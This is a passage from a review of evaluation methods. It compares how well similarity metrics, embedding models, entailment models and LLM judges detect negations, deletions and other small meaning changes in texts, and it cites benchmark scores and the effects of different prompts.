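Both retrained models respond much more to negations and antonyms. The improvement on antonyms suggests that they learned to do more than detect the word "not", though the training data also included some antonyms. NegMPNet became less sensitive to names, which makes it less suitable than the original model for detecting entity edits. NegBLEURT hardly reacts to shuffled words, but comparing it with BLEURT-20 does not isolate the effect of retraining, because BLEURT-20 is a different and much larger version than the one the researchers retrained.

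NegMPNet also became worse at retrieval and clustering. On MTEB, the general benchmark for embeddings, its average score fell from 43.1 to 36.1 on 20 retrieval tasks and from 43.7 to 38.5 on 11 clustering tasks, while classification improved from 65.1 to 70.8. The largest falls were on SciFact (65.6 to 30.8), where the relevant documents may support or refute a scientific claim, and ArguAna (46.5 to 19.5), where the task is to find counterarguments. An embedding that moves contradictory texts apart makes refutations and counterarguments harder to find. The score on a set of finance questions also fell by 23 points, so the retraining probably did some general damage.

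### LLM judges in *Semantic-KG*

Wei and colleagues tested five LLM judges and the entailment model DeBERTa on the same pairs as the similarity metrics. The table shows detection F1 averaged over the four datasets. A baseline that labels every pair similar scores about 0.667.

| Method | Relation deletion | Relation replacement | Entity deletion | Entity replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
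| text-embedding-3-large | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The three stronger judges clearly beat the similarity metrics on replaced relations, but all five judges did worse than BERTScore and the embedding model on deleted entities. One reason may be that similarity scores fall when a text becomes much shorter, while a judge can reasonably decide that a shorter text agrees with a longer one, especially since the prompt did not mention missing facts.

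The judges handled replaced relations better when the replacement was an opposite. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.99 on FinDKG and Oregano, whose replacements are opposites, and 0.77 on Codex and Globi, where the original and edited statements can often both be true. Between the same two pairs of datasets, GPT-4o fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.96 to 0.73. DeBERTa shows the same pattern, so entailment models and language-model judges both seem better at detecting contradictions than other differences in meaning.

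DeBERTa's low scores on deletions are weak evidence about two-way NLI, because Wei and colleagues do not describe how they turned its probabilities into verdicts. They may have checked only whether the original entails the shortened text, or looked only for contradictions, and either check would accept most deletions. Two-way NLI also checks whether the shortened text entails the original, which is meant to catch deletions.

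The prompt also described every pair as "two biomedical statements", including the texts about finance and general knowledge. This mistake had no obvious effect. For deleted entities, the five judges averaged about 0.79 on each of Codex, FinDKG and Oregano, although only Oregano is biomedical. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Checking one claim at a time

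A language-model judge can also be combined with an entailment model. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared direct judging with a method from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating generated answers. In the RAGAS method, a language model splits both texts into individual claims, and a model then checks which claims in each text follow from the other. Precision is the share of the candidate's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the candidate supports.

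If the reference contains two claims and the candidate omits one, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If the candidate reverses one claim instead, all three are 0.5. A long text still dilutes a single error, since one wrong claim among 20 lowers the score by only 0.05, but the program can report which claim failed.

The researchers took answers to 100 questions and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. They used Kendall's tau to measure whether the scores fell in the right order, where −1 is perfect. Six language models prompted directly as judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. RAGAS with GPT-4o mini reached −0.95, and versions that used a small entailment model for the checking reached −0.94 and −0.96. In the fairest comparison, Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the texts and an entailment model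 checked them. The experiments date from 2025 and used mostly small judges, so they may understate what stronger ones can do.

Gharsallah and colleagues tested few edits that preserve the facts. They cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of some entailment-based checkers. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) focuses on such fact-preserving edits, using seven kinds to test six metrics that compare summaries with their sources.

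### Small changes in long documents

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* tests much newer judges, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, alongside GPT-4o and the open model Gemma 4. The researchers took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by negating it, replacing a name or date, or swapping "and" and "or". Each judge rated how similar the original and edited passages were on a scale from 0 to 100.

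All seven judges gave negations the lowest average score and "and"/"or" swaps the highest, but their scores differed widely. Pairs of a single sentence and its negation averaged 18 with both GPT-4o and Gemma, and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, gave 90 or more to 99% of pairs, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A threshold of 90 would therefore fail to flag nearly all of these negations with GPT-5.6 Sol.

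GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed the edits and still given a high score. The prompt asked about shared subject matter and ideas, and if one sentence in 19 differs, 95% of the sentences are still the same. A high score is a sensible answer to that question, but it is of little use to someone checking a medical summary for reversed claims.

Other details affected the scores too:

- Replacing the surrounding sentences with text on an unrelated topic raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and edit, by up to 9.7 points. In the original passage, the edited sentence can contradict its neighbours.
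- GPT-4o and Gemma gave lower scores when the edit came in the first half of the passage, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points. The other judges showed little or no such bias.
- When a judge rated the same single-sentence pair twice, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the judge.

The prompt mattered more than any of these. With the original instructions, Gemma gave passages with a negation an average score of 81. Removing the descriptions of the four score bands raised the average to 91, and using a scale that reserves high scores for equivalent texts lowered it to 64.

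The researchers also had Gemma extract facts from each passage as triples, like those in a knowledge graph, and used a program to calculate the overlap, which should have made the comparison more objective. But Gemma often extracted different triples from the same text, and identical passages scored only 58 on average. An edited pair outscored an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time. *Semantic-KG* reduces this problem by giving the model a fixed list of relations, and an entailment model could avoid exact matching.

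The study includes identical passages but no faithful rewordings, so it does not test whether these judges would rate a rewording above an altered text. Tests by Nikiema and colleagues provide some evidence that GPT-4o would, since it rated texts with synonyms well above negated texts.

Because the program always negates a sentence by inserting "not", a judge could also lower its score in response to that word rather than to the change in meaning. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. Language models changed their answers in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when researchers negated questions the models had answered correctly. Answering a negated question is harder than comparing two sentences, though, so the judges may handle negation better than these figures suggest. A test that reversed meaning without adding "not", and included harmless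 sentences that do contain it, would help settle the matter.
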